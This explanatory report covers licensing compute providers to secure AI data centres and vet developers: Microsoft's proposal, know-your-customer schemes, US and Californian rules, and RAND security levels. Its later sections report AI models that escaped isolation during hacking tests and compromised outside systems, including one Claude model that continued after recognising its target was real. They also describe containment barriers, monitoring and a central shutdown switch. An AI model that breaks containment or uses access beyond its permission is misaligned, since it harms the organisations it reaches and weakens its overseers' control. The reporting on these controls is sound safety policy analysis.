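# Licensing compute providers to secure AI infrastructure and check developers against international safety standards

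## What a compute provider is and what it could be licensed to do

Licensing compute providers is a proposed way of regulating advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the firms that run its data centres. Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in arithmetic operations. A compute provider owns or operates data centres and supplies compute to AI developers, the firms that train the models. A provider would need a licence to run a large AI data centre. To keep it, the provider would have to prove that the facility is secure and check that the developers it serves meet agreed safety standards. No country has a full scheme of this kind, but US export controls include parts of it, and aviation and nuclear regulators have decades of experience with comparable arrangements.

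### How a developer gets its compute

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using a huge body of data. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished numbers to respond to a user. Both require specialised chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Data centre firms install the chips by the tens of thousands and provide land, electricity, cooling and fast connections.

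A developer can own such a facility or rent time in somebody else's. Cloud computing companies rent out machines that customers use remotely, running more or less what they like and paying for what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist firm CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents spare capacity to Anthropic and Google.

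A definition of "compute provider" that covered only firms renting out computing power would miss much of the industry. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest academic case for regulating AI through compute providers, and its definition includes companies that supply only themselves. Otherwise a technology company could escape the rules by labelling its own training runs "internal". The definition leaves out firms that only sell access to a ready-made model, since those firms' customers never control the machines.

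OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. In 2025 about half of that capacity went to research and training and half to serving users. Final training runs are probably the smaller part of the research half, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A licensing scheme that covered only large training runs would therefore leave out most of this computing.

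### Why the data centre is a convenient place to regulate

Code can be carried on a portable drive, and researchers can take their knowledge to another employer or country, but a data centre that draws as much power as a city can't be moved in either way. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five technical reasons for starting with compute: frontier AI requires it, large clusters are hard to hide, physical machines can be withheld from someone in a way that published algorithms can't, compute is measurable, and few companies have enough of it.

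Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its count does not capture every chip. All five companies are American, so the US government could bring most of the world's AI compute under licence without waiting for a treaty.

Although ownership of AI compute is concentrated, each provider can still have many customers. Epoch AI also found that much AI compute is not in the hands of the top developers, so a provider would have to identify the few customers that matter among many that don't. One country's licence also wouldn't reach a developer that rents compute abroad. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work would otherwise move to wherever oversight is weakest.

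Regulators usually decide which models to cover by setting a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required reporting above 10^26 operations, and California now uses the same figure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that they tend to set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25.

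As a rough estimate, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to reach 10^26 operations if each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would take under two days if all of it could work on one run.

The case for compute thresholds is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models, and some researchers want it revised every couple of months. Critics would rather combine several measures, such as the quality of the training data or the design of the model, but there is no standard way to quantify these. A threshold works best as a first filter for choosing which developers to examine, with danger assessed by other means. This suits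 a licensing scheme because providers already meter their customers' usage to bill them.

### Four permissions that go by the name of licensing

People who call for "licensing AI" may have any of four quite different permissions in mind.

| Permission | Who holds it | What it allows | What withdrawing it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model licence | A developer, for one model | Releasing or further training that model | That model only |
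| Developer licence | A developer | Training advanced models at all | All of the firm's advanced training |
| Operating licence | A compute provider | Running a large AI data centre | The facility, for every customer in it |
| Export licence | A seller of chips | Sending given chips to a given buyer, place or use | Future shipments |

The United States has moved towards reviewing individual models without licensing them. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a plan in July 2026 for the government to evaluate advanced models before release. The plan was officially voluntary, though Hess noted doubts that it would be voluntary in practice.

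A developer licence depends on the compute provider to enforce it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines an arrangement in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider confirms the notification before granting access to the machines. A small extension would be a rule that only registered or certified developers may rent enough compute to train such a model. The provider controls access in this design but does not need a licence itself.

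An operating licence adds that requirement. Microsoft proposed one in 2023, and Heim and colleagues point to a model in banking, where a firm may not take federally insured deposits without a charter. A provider that accepts customers without proper checks can lose its permission to operate. A regulator might hesitate to impose this penalty, however, because suspending a large facility would cut off hospitals and retailers along with the developer at fault.

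Export licences are by far the oldest of the four types and the only one that governments already use on a large scale for AI. They apply when chips cross a border. Access to rented compute is easier to adjust later, because a provider can restrict one customer or one job and then restore access. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider provider oversight the more precise instrument. But a government can also attach conditions to an export licence about how the buyer runs its data centre, which makes it more like an operating licence.

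### The two duties

The security duty protects what is inside the facility, including model weights, because anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. Heim and colleagues would also protect the algorithms and the training data. Governments already impose special precautions on data centres that hold health records or arms-related data, so a legal security duty would not be new to the industry. The provider can only do part of the job, though, because physical security does little if the developer's own staff mishandle their passwords.

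The customer duty is the more unusual of the two. Heim and colleagues divide it into record keeping, verification and enforcement. The provider logs how much compute each customer uses, confirms customers' identities and activities, and cuts off those who break the rules. Airlines already check passengers against lists and refuse boarding, and banks identify their customers and block illicit payments. A compute provider can probably tell training from inference and count the operations, but without access to the customer's code and data it cannot confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test.

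Ownership complicates this duty further. Google would be checking both itself and Anthropic, which is its customer and its competitor. Heim and colleagues are right to apply the rules to companies that supply their own compute, but a company's report on itself cannot be trusted as much as a provider's report on a customer, so someone outside the company would have to check it.

### What a provider could check against in late 2026

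The customer duty presupposes a standard, but as of December 2026 no binding worldwide safety standard exists for advanced AI models. Governments have only promised to work towards a common one. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine heads of state or government and nine companies promised on 9 November to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by shared technical standards. Its specific commitments apply to policy makers and developers, not to data centre operators. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft signed.

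Instead, there are regional laws, voluntary certificates and technical guidance, which differ considerably in whom they bind and what an outsider could test.

The European Union comes closest to a binding safety standard. Its AI Act applies to developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU (the Act calls them "providers", which is easy to confuse with compute providers). Developers of models with systemic risk must also manage dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice contains the details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).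 Developers that refuse the code must still obey the Act and show compliance some other way.

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, the Commission's AI Office has been able to test compliance since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A data centre operator has none of these powers. It could check whether a customer had signed the code, but a signature shows little beyond the customer's intentions.

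California's law is also binding, but it largely lets developers set their own standard. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They can redact the published version to protect trade secrets and security. The framework must describe how the developer approaches international standards, but the law doesn't require developers to adopt any particular one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the European maximum for a developer with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million.

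*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design as a way to gather evidence while the technology is moving too fast for fixed rules. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. But SB 53 counts theft of a model's weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so theft would usually go unreported, even though the security duty is meant to prevent it. The law also did not cover the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

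Federal law adds nothing comparable. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it.

The easiest thing for a compute provider to check would be whether a developer holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard that two Geneva-based standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard is international, private auditors test compliance with it, and since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the auditors. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all hold certificates. But the auditor examines how a company manages AI risk, including who is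 responsible, what it documents and how it responds to problems, so a developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, points out that a certificate does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude.

National AI safety institutes judge the model itself. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU but not China, formed a network in 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, as described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the British member. The guidance advises people who run tests on matters such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. It does not bind developers or set a pass mark.

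A pass mark would be hard to set even if governments agreed to have one. The British institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify that a system is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues give some of the reasons. Small changes in how a tester words a question can shift the result considerably, and no tester can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. A bad result can justify stopping a model, but a compute provider holding a customer's clean test report would know only that those particular tests found no problems.

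## Microsoft's 2023 licensing proposal and the US customer-identification rules

Microsoft proposed licensing AI data centres in May 2023, before any of these laws or certificates had taken effect. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier, and the White House had just asked leading companies for safety commitments. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) was partly a response to that request, and it outlines the operating licence in a few pages. Microsoft itself would have needed such a licence.

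### One licence for models and another for data centres

Microsoft's proposal divided the AI industry into three layers, each with its own rules. The top layer is applications, the products people use, such as ChatGPT or a bank's loan-scoring software. Existing law would mostly be enough here, since laws against racial discrimination by banks also apply when they use AI. The middle layer is the models behind the applications. Microsoft wanted a new government agency to license the small number of "highly capable" ones. Their developers would have to announce large training runs in advance and look for dangerous capabilities. Internal and outside experts would test each model before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

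Microsoft also wanted to license data centres, the bottom layer, because it thought a regulator could not otherwise enforce the model licences. An operator would have to pass tests of cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and potentially of compliance with export controls. Microsoft did not say how strong the security would have to be. It seems to have used "safety architecture" mostly to mean a way for the operator to step in and stop an AI system. AI that controls power grids or water systems would run only in licensed facilities, so that the operator could intervene if the application's own emergency stop failed.

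A licence holder would then have four continuing duties:

- Protect highly capable models from attack, and exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator.
- Know the customers who use a model, at least for sensitive purposes, and help the regulator confirm that developers hold the right licences. Microsoft suggested that operators might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.
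- Help to enforce export controls as these develop.
- Make sure that emergency stops work on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

To meet the customer duty, the operator would only have to check that a developer had a licence, because the agency would already have judged the model's safety before issuing it. A public body would therefore decide what counts as safe, which is better than leaving that decision to a cloud company's compliance department. But the United States never created the model licence, so providers cannot carry out this check today.

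Developers would have a matching duty to "know the cloud" by using licensed data centres for their most powerful models. Microsoft argued that developers would still have several suppliers to choose from. They could also build their own facilities and qualify for a licence, as could power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure.

Microsoft favoured starting with a compute threshold to decide which models the scheme should cover, and soon replacing it with a test of what models can do. It gave no figure for the threshold.

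### Whom licensing might shut out

The main criticism of the proposal was that it was regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. In *The atom bomb or the airliner?*, Kahn (2023) described putting this criticism to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a month after the blueprint appeared. A company of Microsoft's size can afford the lawyers and the identity checks, but a start-up or a loose group of open-source programmers may not be able to, and the rules would then protect the companies that had asked for them.

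Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance of AI development would probably not make anyone safer and would concentrate power in a few hands. Fortune's *Big tech warns regulation stifles AI innovation* (2023) reported that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley praised the separation of Silicon Valley from Washington.

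Smith answered by comparing an AI licence to a driving licence, which millions of people have obtained, and told Kahn that open-source developers could qualify too. He added that governments, not companies, write the rules, and he hoped they would accommodate different kinds of developer. Kahn was not convinced. Smith's favourite comparison was civil aviation, where 192 countries have agreed on standards but only a handful of companies can compete in selling airliners, partly because the standards are so hard to meet.

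Regulatory capture is a more serious worry for small compute providers than for start-ups that rent compute. A start-up would not need a data centre licence as long as its provider had one. Small providers compete with Microsoft and would have to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers.

Open models are harder to accommodate because Microsoft's plan would allow a highly capable model to run only in licensed data centres, with monitoring after release. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot meet that condition, since anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. Smith's driving test does not solve this problem. He told the Senate in September 2023 that the effect on open-source models needed deep thought, but offered no solution.

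Another objection is that licensing makes suppliers watch their customers. A cloud company that has to monitor for large training runs will learn when a rival is about to train a new model. Smith would have limited the checks to high-risk or otherwise sensitive uses, and he pointed out that cloud companies already search for malicious accounts and disable them. That is true, but most customers would see a difference between a supplier that looks for hackers and one that reports its customers' research plans to the government.

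### Microsoft's position since 2023

Smith's Senate testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), repeated the proposal but made it slightly stricter by requiring data centre operators to know their customers before they could get a licence. The blueprint had listed this as a duty that followed licensing. Smith also endorsed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, under which an independent body would license advanced models, but Congress did not enact it. He hoped that countries would recognise one another's safety evaluations, so that a system judged safe in one could qualify in another.

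By the summer of 2026, the US government had used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, Smith thought officials were right to act on an urgent security risk, but he objected that they had only one tool and that companies faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He still wanted someone to assess frontier models before release. Beyond that, he asked for "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done", which is much vaguer than his 2023 proposal.

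### Egan and Heim's checks on the largest customers

Microsoft had borrowed the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking without saying much about what a provider would ask its customers. Egan and Heim (2023) worked out the details in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to impose KYC duties on compute providers, beginning with cloud companies and possibly extending to firms that use their own machines.

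The checks would apply only to customers who used about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, which would now take 100,000 H100s about six days. Egan and Heim expected the government to keep revising the threshold, perhaps lowering it as algorithms improved or raising it if society became better at coping with AI.

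A provider could use its billing records to apply this threshold. An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, or 35 million and 56 million chip-hours in this example. A customer who reached the full amount without passing the checks would lose access.

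Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because anyone training a frontier model needs thousands of connected chips and has to negotiate for them in advance. The compute count would still be rough, because developers experiment a great deal before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimated that total use was perhaps two to four times the compute of that run.

The provider would identify who runs the customer company and who owns at least 25% of it, and would ask what the compute was for. It would then watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose. It would have to report some customers to the government, such as those under sanctions, those with unclear funding, and those ordering far more compute than the best current models needed.

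If the government made the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, the provider would also ask the customer to confirm that it followed them. This is similar to the customer duty in an operating licence, though a customer's confirmation is weak evidence that it has complied.

Egan and Heim took two warnings from banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored the rules until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then split their transactions into smaller ones to avoid reports on those above $10,000. An AI developer might similarly divide a project among several providers. The providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Egan and Heim therefore wanted official guidance on what was allowed. They also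 suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the names on both their lists without revealing the others.

Their scheme needs no access to a customer's code or data. The provider would work from chip-hours and the type of cluster ordered, although how much these reveal is a separate technical question. They also worried about regulatory capture, since officials would know much less about AI than the companies they supervised and might come to rely on them. To prevent this, the government would need independent researchers and help from more experienced regulators abroad.

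No government has adopted the scheme. Egan and Heim thought the president could introduce much of it by building on an existing executive order, with light identity checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold. A new order would probably be needed to cover companies that use their own machines.

### The executive orders behind the cloud rule

The existing order was Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. It was a response to hacking rather than AI. Foreign hackers would rent servers from American cloud companies, attack American targets and move to other servers before investigators could catch up. Trump directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order had no compute threshold, so it covered even a foreigner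 who rented one small server.

Trump told Congress in a White House letter (2021) that he was relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use against threats from abroad. The law suited a rule about foreign hackers, but it was a poor basis for checking American AI developers, the customers that matter most.

President Biden added AI to the customer-identification rules in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A US provider would have to report any foreign customer who used its machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly the theoretical peak of 100,000 H100s. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

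Under a different part of the order, anyone in the United States who held a cluster of that size had to report its location and computing power to the government. This part relied on the Defense Production Act instead of the emergency powers, and it did cover American companies that supplied computing power only to themselves.

### The January 2024 proposal

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, set out how the cloud checks would work. Every US provider would collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would have to verify the identities only of foreign customers and of foreigners who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Providers could choose their own methods,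 as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify their procedures to BIS every year.

Under the AI part of the rules, a provider would have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run once it knew, or had good reason to know, about the run. The report would include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates and the model of chip. It would also cover any serious security breaches in the past four years and how the developer protected the model's weights.

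BIS asked about security as well as identity, but set no standard that the answers had to meet. A provider could report that a customer's security was very poor and still serve that customer.

BIS left the compute threshold to a later decision. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the definition was broad enough to cover every sufficiently large model, whether or not its developer had any interest in cyberattacks. The proposal was otherwise narrow, requiring no report when an American developer rented from an American provider or when a company trained its own model in its own data centre. It would not have required reports on OpenAI's training runs on Microsoft's machines or Google's on its own.

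One of BIS's worked examples also shows that the reporting duty could fall on a company that does not own the facility. Company A trains a model for a foreign customer using machines in a facility that company C owns. Company A has to file the report and company C does not, whereas an operating licence would apply first to company C.

The part of the proposal most like a licence was an exemption from the identity checks for providers that showed BIS they had a good programme for detecting and preventing abuse. BIS would consider how well a provider supervised its resellers and whether it cooperated with police, and it could withdraw the exemption at any time. This resembles an operating licence, since the provider proves that its safeguards work and keeps a privilege for as long as they do. But a provider that lost the exemption could stay open and would only have to start checking identities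 like everyone else.

### Objections to the cloud rule, and where it stands

BIS had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021 and received 21. Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because competent hackers know how to get past them. Others worried about cost. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, depending on how many resellers the rule covered, and that verifying customers would cost them between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure assumes that each firm opens no more than 1,000 accounts a year that need checking, which looks low for the biggest cloud companies. It also leaves out any business the firms might lose.

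The main cross-border objection was that foreign customers would move to providers based outside the United States. Commenters raised it about the "special measures" in Trump's order, which would let the Commerce Department restrict or ban cloud accounts for particular foreigners or whole countries. Egan and Heim saw the same danger in their own scheme, especially for customers who care a lot about privacy. They wanted other countries to adopt matching rules, with an international body to align them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. If a country refused, they wanted the United States to try diplomacy first, but said it could then threaten to withhold chips.

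Privacy law creates a more direct conflict. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a foreign agency's demand for personal data is not enforceable in itself unless an international agreement supports it, though a company may still be able to hand the data over on other legal grounds. An American provider could therefore have to end its contract with a German reseller that did not check its customers, while a European regulator could ask the reseller to justify passing their details to the US government. Company records raise few such problems, but the names and home addresses of individual owners are personal data. BIS replied that either the law did not protect the information or an exemption would apply. This gives little assurance to a company that could face a European fine if BIS was wrong.

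BIS also proposed, as several commenters had requested, that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider should not count as a US provider. This would reduce conflicts with foreign law, but it might also let an American company serve foreign customers through a subsidiary without the checks, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller.

The proposal seems to have stalled. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker's automated index of federal rules, shows no final version. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a later presidential document on GovInfo. Trump's own 2021 order is still listed in the March 2026 notice extending the cyber emergency (Federal Register, 2026), so the Commerce Department could still require cloud companies to identify foreign customers. It would need a new legal basis to require reports on AI training,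 and probably also to make foreign resellers check their own customers.

### California's cluster duties

California came closer to making providers check American customers. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, is best known for its safety duties on developers, but it also covered operators of large "computing clusters". It defined these much as Biden's order did, as connected machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

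The duties would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, initially one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the compute for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would have to repeat these checks each time the customer came back for a similar amount of compute. It would have to keep the records for seven years and show them to the state's Attorney General on request. It would also have to be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run its models.

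The bill's customer checks would have covered OpenAI's use of Microsoft's machines, since they applied to American and foreign customers alike. A company training its own model would not have had to run these checks on itself, but it would have had the developer's duties. The bill addressed privacy by letting operators ask for a company's contact details instead of a named employee's. It did not adequately resolve the problem of borders, because a single state's authority over data centres in Iowa or Texas could have been challenged in court.

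Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models by size, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. SB 53, the AI safety law California passed a year later, kept a set of duties for developers but left out those for cluster operators.

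## What counts as secure infrastructure for advanced AI

A licensing inspector would need a security standard, but neither Microsoft's proposal nor the Commerce Department's cloud rule set one. The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND published in 2024. It covers only the theft of a model's weights, and grades a system by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

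### RAND's five levels

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
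| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

At level three, a developer would typically keep every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and let far fewer employees access the weights. It would also run a programme to detect insider threats and hire outside experts to attack its systems. At level five, the weights would sit on an isolated network, and hardware would physically limit how much data could leave it.

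Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware makes a model's weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the hardware let out only one megabit a second, the copy would take about three months, and staff would have a good chance of noticing. That rate would still be enough to send the model's users about 20,000 words of text a second.

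An inspector could test level three fairly directly by hiring a "red team", a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Hiring ten professionals with a budget of $1 million is a small expense next to a data centre that costs billions. But nobody can hire the equivalent of a state agency's thousand best people, so at levels four and five the inspector could only check that the right measures were in place and trust the argument that they would be enough. RAND says only that a level-five system "could plausibly" stop its attackers.

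### The level-five standard, and how near data centres are to it

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) breaks the top level into 43 controls in 10 families, which is closer to a checklist an inspector could use. It is based on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies already use the catalogue, so auditors know how to work with it. NIST proposed versions of the catalogue for AI systems in August 2025, but they are for organisations that build or use AI in general, most of which have no reason to expect attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

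The first version of the level-five standard covers buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to plan. Chip makers, for example, can't add a security feature to a processor they have already designed. Private companies can't grant government security clearances, so related work sorts employees into five grades, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring for those with access to the most sensitive systems. The target date for the whole effort is 2028 or 2029.

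The speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* acknowledges that outsiders can only guess how close today's large data centres are to each level, because companies don't publish a rating. Probably none has reached level five, given that target date. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it.

The security needed to meet each level is also rising. RAND measured attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents let a small group do much more with each of these. Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A facility that met level three in 2024 might not meet it now, even if its security hasn't changed. A licence that listed specific measures would be easy to check but would go out of date, while one that required a facility to withstand a given type of attacker would need new tests whenever attackers improved.

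### What the provider secures and what the developer secures

When a developer rents its compute, neither the developer nor the provider can reach level three alone. The provider controls the building, the guards and technicians, the machines and the network, and it has to keep customers out of one another's systems. The developer writes the code that runs on those machines and decides which employees and AI agents may open the weights. To the provider, a thief using a researcher's stolen login looks like an authorised customer copying its own files.

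Even a well-guarded data centre wouldn't do much to protect some secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five security levels to the ideas behind a model, such as a better training method, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Employees know these ideas and write them down in documents and messages, so a spy might need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, urges governments to require developers, firms that host models, firms that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they each control. This rule is sensible, but two companies can each believe that the other controls a particular system. A compute provider's certificate would therefore need to be accompanied by a developer's certificate and a written list of who is responsible for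 each security control. The developer's certificate would be even more necessary with confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the machine's operator. A company that supplies its own compute, such as Google, would need both certificates.

### The AI systems that got out

RAND's scale mostly covers protection against theft, but in the summer of 2026 two leading developers disclosed that their own AI systems had broken into other organisations during security tests.

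OpenAI was the first to announce the incident, on 21 July, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced so that it could see their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to target it. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

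This is also a poor result on RAND's scale. Level three is supposed to withstand a hostile insider, and here something already inside took over systems it was not authorized to use. That doesn't mean OpenAI's weights were easy to steal, since the company may guard them separately, but an inspector would certainly have asked whether it did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. In six of them, a Claude model accessed the real systems of three organisations. The staff had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was online because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied it, had misunderstood each other.

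Anthropic considers this more like an operational failure than a model pursuing its own aims, and the details mostly support that. Claude was doing the hacking exercise it had been given. But one of the three models continued after recognising that its target was real. Another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and only the newest stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases.

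Irregular is a specialist firm whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. If such a firm can leave a test environment online by mistake, inspectors should test a company's isolation rather than rely on its description. Certifying the data centre would not have revealed this mistake, which arose between a developer and its testing contractor.

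### OpenAI's pauses and its new controls

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also tightened the isolation of its research machines, so that one compromised job or service should not be enough to give a model internet access. If a serious alarm went off and staff could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expected them to pause the job.

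On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. That looks much slower than the August rule allowed. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

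OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting controls. A model moves from research to use by staff to release outside the company, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment, or training a model to behave as intended, can yet prevent harm by itself. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) adds that OpenAI also cited the limits of its monitoring and of internet security when it decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

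日本時事新聞 describes three barriers around a model at the research stage. A restricted software environment limits what the model can touch, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer it runs on, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks internet access. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways through these barriers. It also monitors everything its frontier models produce, and if a model reaches the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts security staff.

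OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a separate, central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the switch itself fails, as it should with a safety device. The switch acts on the machinery that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program.

The second stage is awkward for a licensing scheme because a data centre could pass every containment test and still host a model that the developer has deliberately let out of containment. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more on alignment and monitoring from then on.

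### The European Commission's response

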